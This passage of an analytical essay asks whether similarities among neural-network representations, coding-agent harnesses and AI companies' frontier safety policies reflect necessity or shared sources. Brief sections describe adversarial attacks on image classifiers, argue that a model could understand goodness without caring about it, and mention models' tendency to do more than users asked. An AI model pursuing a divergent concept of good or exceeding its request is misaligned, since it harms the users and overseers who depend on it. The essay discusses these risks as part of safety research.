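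Cárdenas Piepereit also compared four trained models and concluded from their CKA scores that architecture predicted similarity better than the organisation that trained them. The three left-to-right models scored between 0.16 and 0.42 with one another, and none scored above 0.11 with FLAN-T5, the fourth model. But all four models came from different organisations, so the study can't measure how much a shared developer matters. FLAN-T5 was also trained differently, which could explain its low scores just as well as its architecture. Neighbour overlap didn't separate FLAN-T5 from the other three at all.

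Usama and Chang found that networks were more alike on questions most of them got wrong than on questions most of them got right. The average CKA was 0.897 on questions that at most four of the 14 models got right, and 0.830 on questions that at least ten got right. We would expect the reverse if networks were alike because they had all learned the same facts. Width can't easily explain the gap, because the same models answered both sets of questions, and neighbour overlap showed it too. The pattern was clear for science and popular misconceptions, nearly absent for common sense and reversed for maths. Usama and Chang suggest that maths is different because it allows few correct methods, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

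### Different photographs from one collection

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. It makes a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of these models on two sets of face photographs with none in common. When each set had 100 photographs or fewer, the models reproduced their own training pictures. When each had 100,000, the two models produced nearly identical faces from the same noise, and these faces didn't resemble any training photograph.

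This discovery is less independent than it looks, because both sets were samples of the same collection. Two pollsters who interview different people in the same town will get similar results if they each interview enough people. Their agreement is good evidence of what people in that town think, but weak evidence of what people in another town think.

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, worked out how much of the agreement comes from these shared statistics. In the simplest case, a model has to guess the true brightness of one pixel from a noisy value. If it knows only the pixel's average μ and variance λ across the photographs, and the noise has variance σ², its best guess from a noisy value x is

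guess = μ + (x − μ) × λ / (λ + σ²)

Suppose the average is 100, both variances are 900 and the noisy value is 160. The guess is 130, halfway between the average and the noisy value. The averages of two random samples of 100,000 photographs would typically differ by about 0.13, so models trained on them would make almost the same guess even if they shared no photographs. A model trained only on brighter photographs, with an average of 140 and a variance of 400, would guess about 146.

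For whole pictures, the formula also uses how the pixels vary together. Wang and colleagues found that this simple calculation predicted much of what real diffusion models produced, even when the models had different architectures. They then sorted the faces along one of the main ways the faces varied, and trained models on different parts of the range. From the same starting noise, these models produced pictures that were less similar to each other than those from models trained on random samples.

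The calculation doesn't explain everything, because real networks trained on separate samples differed by much more than it predicts. They also differ in details. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) reports that two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces diverged when denoising pictures that contained only a little noise.

Some of the agreement depends on the method of generating pictures. Wang and colleagues point out that several older kinds of image generator can learn the same faces but assign them to different starting noise, so two such generators could turn the same noise into different pictures.

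Whether the collection counts as a shared source depends on the claim. If the claim is that any good generator of pictures like these must learn certain statistics, the collection is part of the environment, and the agreement supports the claim. But if the claim is about faces in general, the collection is a shared source, and both models have learned any bias in how people chose and cropped the photographs.

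### Translating without a dictionary

Text-embedding models turn a passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models may give the same passage different numbers. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues built vec2vec, which translates one model's numbers into another's and was trained without information about which lists come from the same passage.

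The translator works somewhat like a person lining up two unlabelled star maps by the shape of the constellations. It learns to make its translations indistinguishable from the second model's real output. Translating there and back must also roughly recover the original numbers, and similar passages must remain similar after translation.

Jha and colleagues trained the translator on a million passages for each model, with no passage in both sets. They then gave it new passages and checked how often its translation was closest to the right one out of 8,192. Between models built on different earlier networks, it was right 82% to 100% of the time. This is good evidence that the models' representations are alike in detail, since there would be no way to tell how to line up two shapeless clouds of points.

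Three of the five main models were built on the same earlier network, BERT. Their lists of numbers were so similar that using one model's list unchanged in place of another's found the right passage at least 99% of the time. Their similarity probably comes mostly from this common ancestry.

For the other pairs, Jha and colleagues varied the architecture but took both sets of passages from one dataset of questions and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, which the translator had not trained on, its accuracy between models with different ancestors fell to between 1% and 60%, still far above the chance level of about 0.01%. Its accuracy to and from CLIP, which learned from pictures as well as text, ranged from near zero to 72%. Text models therefore share much more than a rough sorting into topics, but we don't know how similar they would be if they had learned from very different writing.

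The amount of data also affects how much networks agree. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that models agree more about common words than about rare ones. They suggest that each representation combines a signal shared by every model, biases from the model's architecture and training method, and random error from limited data. Their results fit a random error inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that appears four times as often would have half the error.

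In this account, the signal is a list of each thing's attributes. A lemon, for example, is yellow and sour. Models trained on text learn these attributes from what people write rather than directly from the world. If writers everywhere repeated the same mistake about lemons, more data would make the models agree more closely on the mistake.

Cárdenas Piepereit's results also suggest that patterns in writing explain part of the similarity between the networks. Two of the four models clearly placed words on related topics closer together than chance at every layer tested, as we would expect if they had learned which words tend to appear together. Only one model did the same for synonyms.

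### Chance in the analysis

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to break a network's representations into features. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a mention of Paris, and only a few are active at once. If these features were the network's real building blocks, we would expect to find the same ones each time we trained an autoencoder on that network.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same network and data with different random starting numbers. In one case with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features matched when the autoencoder had 512 of them, but only 54.5% did when it had 32,768. The two studies used different networks and may have counted matches differently, so their percentages aren't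 directly comparable. But the second study suggests that the more finely we divide a representation, the more the division depends on chance.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an old OpenAI language model. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in hardly any. Removing the recurring features damaged the autoencoder's reconstruction of the network far more than removing four times as many unstable features, those that rarely reappeared. The unstable features were more often about word fragments or punctuation.

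Even the unstable features weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of the representation but divided it up differently. Similarly, two surveyors would get different numbers for the same field if one measured it along its north–south and east–west lines and the other along the diagonals.

The network was the same in every run, so these differences came from the analysis tool and are not evidence that separately trained networks differ. But they are a good reason not to conclude that a feature is necessary just because one analysis found it, and to check whether a broader description would match across runs.

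### How independent are human brains?

Brains and artificial networks differ greatly in structure and in how they learn, so a close match between them would seem to be strong evidence that the world allows few good representations. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The vision models processed the same photographs, and the language models processed human-written captions of them.

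More capable models were more like brains, with a correlation between performance and likeness of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. Shen and colleagues measured likeness with CKA, so the better models' width may have raised their scores. In their conference slides on this work, *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues report that the correlations fell to 0.54 and 0.31 after they controlled for model size. Size probably explains part of the pattern, but not all of it.

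The 36 language models also amount to fewer than 36 independent cases. For example, they include a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and a model that developers made from it. Counting the two as independent is the mistake Felsenstein warned biologists about.

Other research gives mixed results. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies and concluded that, on the whole, larger and better language models match brain activity more closely. But when one of those studies compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width and architecture, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. In another, models trained on 100 million words, roughly the amount a child might encounter, were nearly as brain-like as models trained on billions.

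Shen and colleagues suggest that brain-like representations may be "a necessary stepping stone" to higher ability, because they appear before performance improves during training. A model's earlier likeness to brains helped predict its later performance in 9 of 10 tests, while earlier performance helped predict later likeness in only 3. This is weak evidence of necessity, because a step that usually comes first may not be required. Most babies crawl before they walk, for example, but some walk without ever crawling. To test the claim, researchers would have to prevent a model from developing the brain-like representation and see whether it still improved.

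The bigger problem is that these models learned from people. Language models train on text that people wrote, so their resemblance to brains may come from that text rather than from independent convergence. Vision models are somewhat more independent, but people chose what to photograph and how to frame it, and often supplied the labels too.

This could help explain why the correlation was so much stronger for language models. Shen and colleagues instead suggest that language requires more abstract thinking, which pushes brains and models towards the same solutions. We can't tell from their data which explanation is right. A better test would use networks that had never learned from anything people wrote, labelled or chose to photograph, such as ones trained on video from cameras fixed to wild animals.

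### Natural or convergent abstractions?

An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail. Describing every atom in an apple would take around 10²⁵ numbers, but a handful are enough to catch the apple. Alignment researchers disagree about why different minds would end up with the same abstractions.

On one view, abstractions are natural, meaning that they come from the world itself. In the standard example, the molecules of a gas move in countless ways, but nearly everything that matters from a distance depends on a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Any sufficiently capable mind that studied gases should therefore discover temperature.

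The more modest view is that abstractions are merely convergent. Similar learners with similar data, under similar pressure to save memory and predict well, form similar summaries, but a different learner might not. Supporters of this view would expect aliens to discover arithmetic and solid objects, because these are useful almost anywhere, but to have concepts like chairs and promises only if they lived somewhat as we do or studied us.

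If abstractions are natural, capable learners should converge on them, but convergence doesn't show that they are natural. Of Powell and Mariscal's measures, the two sides disagree mainly about scope, which is how much we could change the learner and its surroundings before the convergence disappeared.

The pressure on a learner sometimes can't be separated from the structure of the world. Wings, for example, evolved repeatedly because the laws of physics limit how an animal can fly. The distinction still matters because other pressures come from the learner, such as how much it can remember or whether it relies on sight or smell. Abstractions that depend on these could be widespread on Earth without being natural.

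Another objection is that things are similar only relative to some way of measuring them. A very dark red and a very dark blue are close together if we measure colours by their amounts of red, green and blue, but far apart if we measure them by hue. Natural categories would then require a natural way of measuring similarity. Some defenders reply that information theory avoids this problem, because how well one fact predicts another doesn't depend on how we choose to measure them. Critics answer that nobody has yet shown that this approach picks out a single best set of concepts.

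The comparisons between networks fit the modest view better. Translation between text models worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of text and when one model had also learned from pictures, and image generators diverged when they were trained on different photographs. But this is not strong evidence against natural abstractions, because imperfect networks might differ now and still be approaching the same concepts. If so, the differences between architectures should shrink as networks improve.

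### Apples and toasters

Image classifiers, networks that name what is in a picture, provide a more direct test. An ordinary classifier gives most photographs the same labels as people do, but it may not have the same concept of an apple as we do. Someone who knows how the classifier works can change the pixels of an apple photograph so slightly that people hardly notice, and the classifier will label it a toaster with high confidence.

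Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several copies of each picture at different resolutions, and required them to give the same answer for all the copies. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. An attacker had to add a dark outline to turn a cloud into a mountain, so that the white parts looked like snow. The attacker turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and giving it spikes.

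Supporters of the modest view take this as evidence that human-like visual concepts depend on how we build the learner. The ordinary classifiers were trained on plenty of photographs and classified them well, but still ended up with different concepts from ours. This is a good argument against assuming that a network shares a concept with us just because it agrees with us on everyday examples.

The result from Fort and colleagues is a weaker argument against natural abstractions. An elephant is still an elephant when it walks away and looks smaller and blurrier. They required the same answer at every resolution, which may have taught the classifiers this fact about the world when ordinary training had not. The more human-like concepts would then be natural, and the ordinary classifiers would have learned poorly. To decide between these readings, we would need to know whether very different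 designs also produce human-like concepts once they become hard to fool.

### Do models share our concept of good?

Language models often agree with people about which actions are kind or cruel. If "good" is a natural abstraction, capable models should end up with nearly the same concept as ours, and letting them make important decisions would be less dangerous. If it is only convergent, a model's concept might match ours in familiar situations but differ in unusual ones, or when the model optimizes hard for whatever it classifies as good. The model could then rate as excellent a plan that people find horrifying.

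One argument that goodness isn't natural in this sense comes from evolutionary psychology. Human moral instincts seem to be adaptations to life as a social primate that cooperates in large groups, mostly with individuals who aren't close relatives. Intelligent creatures that lived more like ants might have very different instincts. Our idea of goodness could then be common to every human culture without being common to all minds.

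The reply is that instincts and concepts are different. People are neither completely selfish nor completely selfless, but they understand both ideas. A model could likewise understand human goodness without having evolved as a primate. This seems right, but it means a model could also understand goodness without caring about it.

Usama and Chang found an example of information that models have but hardly use. They trained a detector on one model's internal numbers to predict whether its answer would be correct, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% they would have got by always predicting the more common outcome. When they removed this information from the models, 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers changed. Since the detector was so weak, it may have missed the information that the models rely on. Even so, finding a concept inside a model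 doesn't show that it guides the model's behaviour.

Agreement on everyday moral questions can't settle whether models and people share a concept of good, because models learned from what people have written about such questions. Researchers could learn more by adapting the searches used to attack image classifiers. They could look for the actions that a model rates as most clearly good, including very strange ones, and ask people whether they agree. If people still judged the top-rated actions good after a long search, that would be much better evidence of a shared concept.

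## Why do coding agents look so alike?

Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February, and its owner asks a coding agent to fix it. The language model inside the agent writes a command to search the program's files for the word "leap". The harness runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. The model reads the output and writes a command to open one of the files. This continues until the model has changed the code and the program passes its tests.

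mini-SWE-agent, a harness of roughly 100 lines that researchers built as a minimal baseline, works like this:

1. Put some general instructions and the user's task into a list of messages.
2. Stop if the agent has reached its limit on cost or number of steps.
3. Send the whole list to the model, and add the model's reply to the list.
4. Run the command in the reply, and add its output to the list.
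5. Go back to step 2, unless the model has submitted its work.

Larger harnesses put more elaborate tools, memory and permissions around the same loop.

People usually trace the loop to ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022. In ReAct, a language model alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking an action, and sees the result of each action before continuing. Many harnesses descend from earlier ones. For example, *You don't need long context* (2026) uses mini-SWE-agent for its coding tasks and a close adaptation of it for everything else.

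### How alike are they?

Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents.

| Main control structure | Agents | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | 1 | A program runs the same stages in the same order every time |
| User-driven loop | 1 | The user picks the files and starts each round of edits |
| ReAct loop | 7 | The model picks each action after seeing the result of the last one |
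| Phased loop | 2 | The harness moves the model through stages with different tools |
| Tree search | 2 | The agent tries several actions from the same point and compares the branches |

Eleven of the 13 agents combine several kinds of loop. Aider, the user-driven agent, runs the tests after each edit and sends any errors back to the model, repeating this for a few rounds. A setting in Moatless Tools determines whether the same single-step agent runs in a plain loop or in a tree search.

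We can't treat seven out of 13 as an estimate for the whole field, because Rombaut left out agents that were nearly the same as others on the list. The list still includes some related agents. SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent come from the same team, and DARS-Agent is a copy of SWE-agent's code with tree search added.

Rombaut found that the agents converge on some features and diverge on others. Every agent that lets the model choose its own actions can read, search, edit and run code, which is unsurprising because fixing a bug consists mostly of those four activities. mini-SWE-agent does all four through the command line, while other agents have dozens of separate tools.

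Five of the agents also edit files in a similar way. The model quotes the passage it wants to change and supplies a replacement. This works better than giving line numbers, which models often get wrong. Rombaut at one point calls the five agents' choice independent, but later leaves open whether they imitated one another. The tool's name suggests at least some imitation. OpenHands and SWE-agent both call it "str_replace_editor", and so does Agentless when it runs on Anthropic's models. Three teams are unlikely to have invented that name separately, even if the method is the best one available.

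Five of the seven agents built mainly for benchmarks run commands inside a Docker container, a sealed-off environment that protects the rest of the computer. Rombaut attributes this to the danger of letting an agent run code unsupervised. That danger does require some form of isolation, but not Docker in particular. The standard benchmark already uses Docker to run its tests, so these developers already had it available. Agents built for everyday use vary much more. Codex restricts commands through the operating system, Cline keeps snapshots so the user can undo changes, and Aider relies on the user to supervise.

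The agents diverge most in how they shorten long conversations, how they store their history and how they divide work between models. Rombaut suggests that agents converge where an outside constraint has determined the design and diverge where nobody has found the best one. But they could also diverge because several designs are equally good, or converge because developers copied an early design that happened to work.

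### Seven parts, sometimes empty

In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined eleven systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They divide every harness into seven subsystems.

| Subsystem | In mini-SWE-agent | In a larger harness |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | A simple repeated cycle | OpenHands logs every event and can run actions in parallel |
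| Connection to the model | One call and one template | Hermes has profiles for 29 model providers |
| Tools | The command line only | Claude Code has 43 tools |
| Memory | The full conversation, never shortened | In Codex, a second agent sorts memories from past sessions |
| Permissions | Limits on cost and steps | Codex combines written rules, a reviewing model and a sandbox |
| Coordination of several agents | None | Claude Code's agents can start further agents |
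| Extensions | Replaceable Python components | Codex users can install plugins from a marketplace |

The list of seven subsystems is a useful way to describe harnesses, but it is weak evidence that they converged. Barbaste and colleagues count mini-SWE-agent as having all seven, even though it can't coordinate several agents. If a harness can lack a subsystem and still be counted as having it, every harness will fit the list.

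The two studies also draw their categories differently. Barbaste and colleagues describe all eleven of their systems, including Aider, as variations on ReAct. Rombaut puts Aider in a separate category because the user does the navigating. Barbaste and colleagues also count eight fundamentally different editing strategies, while Rombaut emphasises a trend towards one.

Their results on memory seem to conflict even more. Rombaut counts seven ways of managing long conversations and treats the problem as unsolved. Barbaste and colleagues report that seven of their eleven systems have a language model summarise the conversation once it reaches a certain length, and call this a de facto standard. Most of the difference probably comes from the samples. Rombaut's sample includes many research agents, which often avoid long conversations by limiting the number of steps or by starting afresh at each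 stage. Products have to support users who keep working for hours. Every model can take in only a limited amount of text, so a harness for long sessions has to drop or shorten something, but this limit doesn't determine how.

### Does the task require a loop?

The best argument for the loop is that a programmer often can't choose the next step before seeing the result of the last one. This argument holds no matter how many harnesses use the loop. If a repair takes ten steps and each step has three possible results, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways it could go. Someone writing a plan in advance would have to cover them all or guess. An agent that sees each result has to deal only with the one that occurs. Thermostats used feedback for much the same reason long before language models existed.

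The number of systems adds little to this argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that all eleven systems in Barbaste and colleagues' study took the loop from ReAct, and a 30% chance that a developer would choose the loop if it were optional. If we start out 10% confident that the loop is necessary, the builders' formula raises that to 29% after we see all eleven systems use it, and to 27% after we see just one.

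Agentless, the fixed pipeline in Rombaut's study, is the clearest counterexample. It first asks a model which files probably contain the fault, then which functions, then which lines. Next it asks for possible repairs, 20 by default, and picks one by majority vote. The model never runs a command or sees whether an earlier repair failed. According to Rombaut, its developers showed that it could match or beat agents with loops on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software.

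So repairing a well-described fault doesn't require a loop. Agentless makes up for the missing feedback by trying many repairs at once, which is possible because the task always has the same stages. This approach is much less likely to work for an open-ended request such as "find out why the website is slow", where the first measurement determines what to look at next. For such tasks, the loop probably has the second grade of necessity, meaning alternatives exist but perform worse.

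mini-SWE-agent is a counterexample to a different claim. It keeps the loop but leaves out nearly everything else, and its developers report that it solves at least 74% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark. The figures that other developers had reported by spring 2026 were 77.6% for OpenHands, 72.7% for Claude Code and 69.1% for Codex. Codex has more than a million lines of code.

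The developers ran these tests with different models and settings, so we can't conclude that mini-SWE-agent is a better harness than Codex. Rombaut thinks the model affects the score more than the harness does. Some of the benchmark's problem descriptions also give away the solution. And a harness that makes 40 attempts and submits the best one can outscore a harness that does better per attempt but makes only one. A fairer comparison would run every model in every harness, as *Pairing Matters* (2026) does.

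The scores are still good evidence that a harness can solve many of these problems without 43 tools or a team of agents. They don't show whether people can do without those things in daily work. For example, a harness scores no higher for asking before it deletes a file or letting the user interrupt. mini-SWE-agent also crashes when a conversation exceeds the model's limit. Even this minimal harness has gained parts over time, including a limit on running time and a rule that stops the agent after several badly formatted replies in a row.

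### Two things that all eleven left out

Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven systems they studied runs its agent on a general-purpose framework such as LangChain, a widely used library of components for building agents. They checked each system's list of required software and searched about four million lines of code.

None of the eleven uses embeddings to search code either. An embedding search compares passages by meaning, so a query about "signing in" might find a function named "authenticate". The harnesses instead search for exact words and patterns, or follow the code's structure. Barbaste and colleagues argue that this suits programming because code is full of exact names and changes so often that an index of embeddings soon goes out of date.

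Both explanations are plausible, but an agent can work with a LangChain-style library or an embedding search. Rombaut's sample includes Prometheus, which runs on LangChain's sister library LangGraph, and Moatless Tools, which has an embedding search. These are research projects with few users, so they are weak evidence that the same choices would work well in a popular product.

The eleven teams may also have taken the same advice. In December 2024, Anthropic warned developers in a guide that frameworks can hide what the model receives. In a later guide, it favoured looking things up when needed over building an index beforehand. Barbaste and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the teams followed this guidance or learned the same lessons themselves. Anthropic did allow a mixture of the two approaches in the later guide, so the teams went further than its advice by using no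 embeddings at all.

*Harness Engineering* ends with advice to developers, which includes avoiding frameworks and embedding-based code search. Its main evidence is that none of the eleven systems uses them. Developers who follow this advice will make the next survey look even more unanimous without having tested anything. However, Barbaste and colleagues tell anyone who thinks embeddings would help to prove it on a separate set of tasks first.

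### From rediscovery to copying

Barbaste and colleagues had already studied eight of the systems in April 2026, so in July they could see what had changed. They conclude that the convergence was mostly independent rediscovery in April, but that much of it was traceable copying by July.

There is very good evidence that some coding agents copy others. Claude Code lets users attach their own commands, called hooks, to events with names such as "PreToolUse" and "UserPromptSubmit". Codex adopted these names, added one event of its own, and can now import a user's Claude Code sessions and settings. OpenHands reads plugins in Claude Code's format. Such copying is often sensible, because existing hooks and plugins may then work with little change. But the names are necessary only for compatibility with Claude Code, not for writing software.

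Some developers credit their sources. A comment in Hermes says that its text-matching method was "inspired by OpenCode", and OpenCode's code credits Cline and Gemini CLI. Hermes and OpenCode were added to the study only in July, so their comments are evidence of copying but not of a change since April.

The evidence that the earlier convergence was independent is much weaker. Barbaste and colleagues read source code, which can show that a name was borrowed but seldom that an idea was. They write in one passage that OpenHands arrived independently at Claude Code's way of dividing its instructions into a fixed part and a changing part, but in another they list the same feature among those OpenHands adopted from Claude Code. They also had no Claude Code source newer than March, so they could compare source code across the quarter for at most seven systems.

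Different-looking code isn't good evidence of independence either. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) makes this point about programs that coding agents rewrote with the original at hand. This matters for coding agents themselves because Claude Code's source had leaked in March. Within days, a project called Claw Code had rebuilt Claude Code's architecture in two programming languages and attracted about 100,000 stars, which are bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub.

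Some of the convergence didn't last. In April, nearly all the built-in instructions that mentioned Git told the model not to commit changes (record them in the project's history) unless the user asked. Barbaste and colleagues report that all of them did, but OpenHands was already teaching its model to commit. By July, Mistral Vibe had dropped the rule and was telling its model how to write commits, and the instructions for OpenAI's newest models no longer mentioned committing.

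Six harnesses also had similar warnings against doing more than the user asked for. Barbaste and colleagues treat these as independent responses to a common fault in language models. They may be right, but the warning is necessary only while models have that fault. OpenAI dropped it from the instructions for its newest models too.

### Did LangChain arrive independently?

LangChain eventually built its own harness, Deep Agents. It can start other agents and keep a to-do list. It reads project instructions from AGENTS.md and loads packaged instructions, known as skills, from SKILL.md files. Barbaste and colleagues write that LangChain "independently adopted the corpus's conventions" and take this as support for those conventions.

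The file names are very unlikely to be the same out of necessity. A team that wanted to package instructions for a model could have called the file GUIDE.txt, recipe.yaml or almost anything else. As with Babbage's tables of logarithms, the match points to a shared source. The name SKILL.md comes from a published specification, which also requires each file to begin with a name and a description. Nine of the eleven harnesses use the format, so a new harness that adopts it can use skills that people have already written.

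The ideas behind the files are less arbitrary, since any team whose instructions no longer fit comfortably into a conversation might think of showing the model a short list and loading the full text on request. But LangChain was following other harnesses' conventions, so we can't count its to-do lists and extra agents as independent inventions without separate evidence. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (2026) compares Deep Agents with two other harnesses that began from opposing design philosophies, and describes their convergence as "real but not fully independent".

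Shared arbitrary details suggest copying, but a lack of them doesn't show that two harnesses were designed independently, because someone who copies a harness can remove such details. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026) hid marks in harnesses and had language models revise the harnesses automatically. One kind of mark survived when the models copied, edited or renamed the code, but disappeared when they were asked to make the code more general.

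### Letting a program design the harness

If people copy one another's harnesses, we might learn more by having a program search for good ones. Barbaste and colleagues describe a system by Lin and colleagues that does this. It started with a harness that was little more than a loop and a command line, and repeatedly revised it using records of the agent's performance. The final harness solved 71.9% of SWE-bench Verified and also worked with other families of models. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points, tools added 3.3 and extra processing around the loop added 2.2, while the revised general instructions lowered the score by 2.3.

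This is better evidence for memory and tools than the fact that many companies have them, because Lin and colleagues measured what each part contributed. But their search can't show whether the loop is necessary, because it started with the loop already in place.

Other searches have the same limitation. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) starts its search from mini-SWE-agent's loop and requires every new version to extend that agent. A new version can change what happens at each step, but the search is much more likely to produce an improved loop than something like Agentless. Lenski's twelve populations of bacteria likewise all inherited the same machinery.

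*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) also starts with a ReAct loop, but deliberately leaves out any advice about running tests or checking work. If such a rule appears later, according to the paper, the search must have derived it from the agent's recorded attempts. The rule can't have come from the starting harness, but it could still have come from a language model that proposes the changes, since such a model was probably trained on many guides telling programmers to run their tests.

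A more independent search would start with two unconnected functions, one that calls a model and one that runs a command. Changes to this code could be random or come from a model trained only on text from before 2022. Researchers could also start from Agentless's pipeline. If loops kept appearing from such different starting points, that would be much stronger evidence of a constraint than another company releasing a harness with a loop.

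### When models learn the harness

Developers increasingly train models inside harnesses, which can turn an arbitrary convention into a useful one. *CodeScout* (2026), for example, trains models to find relevant code using OpenHands' software and a standard set of command-line tools. A model trained this way gets a lot of practice, but only with one harness's conventions.

Some harnesses already adapt to what a model has learned. When Codex shortens a conversation in the middle of a task, it puts the starting information just above the user's last message. Rombaut explains that this matches the placement the model learned in training. For OpenAI's models, OpenCode replaces its usual editing tools with a format modelled on Codex's, while other companies' models get ordinary text replacement.

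A convention can become entrenched in this way, as the QWERTY keyboard did. If a model works best with one editing format, developers building a new harness for it have good reason to use that format, even if another would have worked just as well before training. As the harness becomes more popular, other developers have more reason to train their models on the same format. The convention would be necessary in the second grade, but only for models with that training.

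We don't know how strong this effect is. OpenCode's developers evidently thought it worth maintaining two editing formats, but their choice doesn't show how much worse the models would do with the other format. The harness from Lin and colleagues' search worked across four model families, which suggests that its main parts don't depend on one company's training. However, those families may all have learned from similar harnesses.

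Researchers could measure the effect by training two copies of the same model in harnesses that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as tool names and edit format, and then swapping the harnesses. If both copies did worse after the swap, the drop would show how much the conventions mattered only because the model was trained on them. If both copies did better with the same format, that format would probably have a real advantage.

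## Why do AI companies' safety policies look so alike?

Suppose a company tests a new language model and finds that it could help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon. The company's frontier safety policy should set out in advance what the company does next. For example, it may have to block dangerous requests, protect the model better against theft and delay its release until both measures work.

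Most policies rely on if-then rules of this kind. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm, usually by helping with biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. The "then" is a set of safeguards, some of which limit what users can do with the model, while others protect its weights, the internal numbers a thief would have to copy to run it.

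METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve companies' policies in December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives these totals:

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the released model | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the policy | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
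| Protection of the weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out the model's full abilities | 7 |

The policies of six companies (Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) include all nine elements, while Cohere's includes only four. There seems to be no later count. METR's *Published company policies*, an index from November 2026, lists newer versions of Anthropic's policy but no new totals.

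The elements that all twelve share are fairly general. For example, Anthropic and Cohere both count as having "safeguards", but Anthropic's are meant to stop people from making weapons that could kill on a huge scale, while Cohere's policy is about risks such as malware and illegal discrimination.

METR had also proposed the idea of such policies in 2023 and helped some of the companies write theirs, so some of the similarity it found probably came from its own influence. Its first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three policies, all of which had capability thresholds. By 2025, three of the twelve policies had no thresholds, so the policies became less alike as more companies joined.

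### One outline and its descendants

METR was called ARC Evals when it published its outline of a good policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asks a company to settle five things:

- which dangerous abilities would make it unsafe to continue
- which protections it needs to contain them
- how it will test for them
- whether it will pause if its protections fall behind
- how outsiders can check that it keeps its word

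Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September 2023, a week before the outline appeared, but the two were not independent. In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals for a framework that "inspired our approach". Anthropic also modelled its safety levels loosely on the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), the company would score each model's risks as low, medium, high or critical. It would release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and stop developing a model if it couldn't bring the risk below critical. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* describes the framework as using new terms but structurally similar to ARC Evals' outline.

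Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out in May 2024. Its first footnote cites the British government, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI, and it ends with thanks to METR for its expertise. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later.

Some of the numbers match too. Google DeepMind planned to test its models after every three months of further training, and to leave a sixfold safety margin in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms and data. Anthropic's first policy had the same interval and margin. The danger doesn't require either number. In October 2024, Anthropic changed the interval to six months and dropped the sixfold margin, saying that the science was too immature to fix a precise one. Google DeepMind cited Anthropic's policy, so it probably took the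 numbers from there, though both companies could have got them from METR.

The best candidate for a second invention is a board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, which is older than any of these documents. OpenAI (2023) described it in a statement for a British summit on AI safety. The board had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability threshold, and had already reviewed GPT-4. OpenAI noted that it had some features of a responsible scaling policy, such as its focus on the most capable systems. But the board decided only whether to release a model, not whether to train it.

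That leaves one invention of the full design and perhaps one earlier invention of part of it. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's. With a shared source this well documented, twelve policies are hardly better evidence that the design is necessary than one would be.

### Pressure, imitation and professional norms

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. Untangled's *The Responsible AI Cage* explains that they saw hospitals, universities and government agencies growing more alike without obviously getting better. This was at odds with Max Weber's argument that bureaucracy spread because it was efficient. The post *We ask...why there is such startling homogeneity of organizational forms and practices* quotes their answer, that three forces make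 organisations alike. All three have left traces in AI policy that can be dated.

| Force | How it works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Someone with power over the organisation expects the practice | The British government calls for such policies in 2023; California requires them by law in 2025 |
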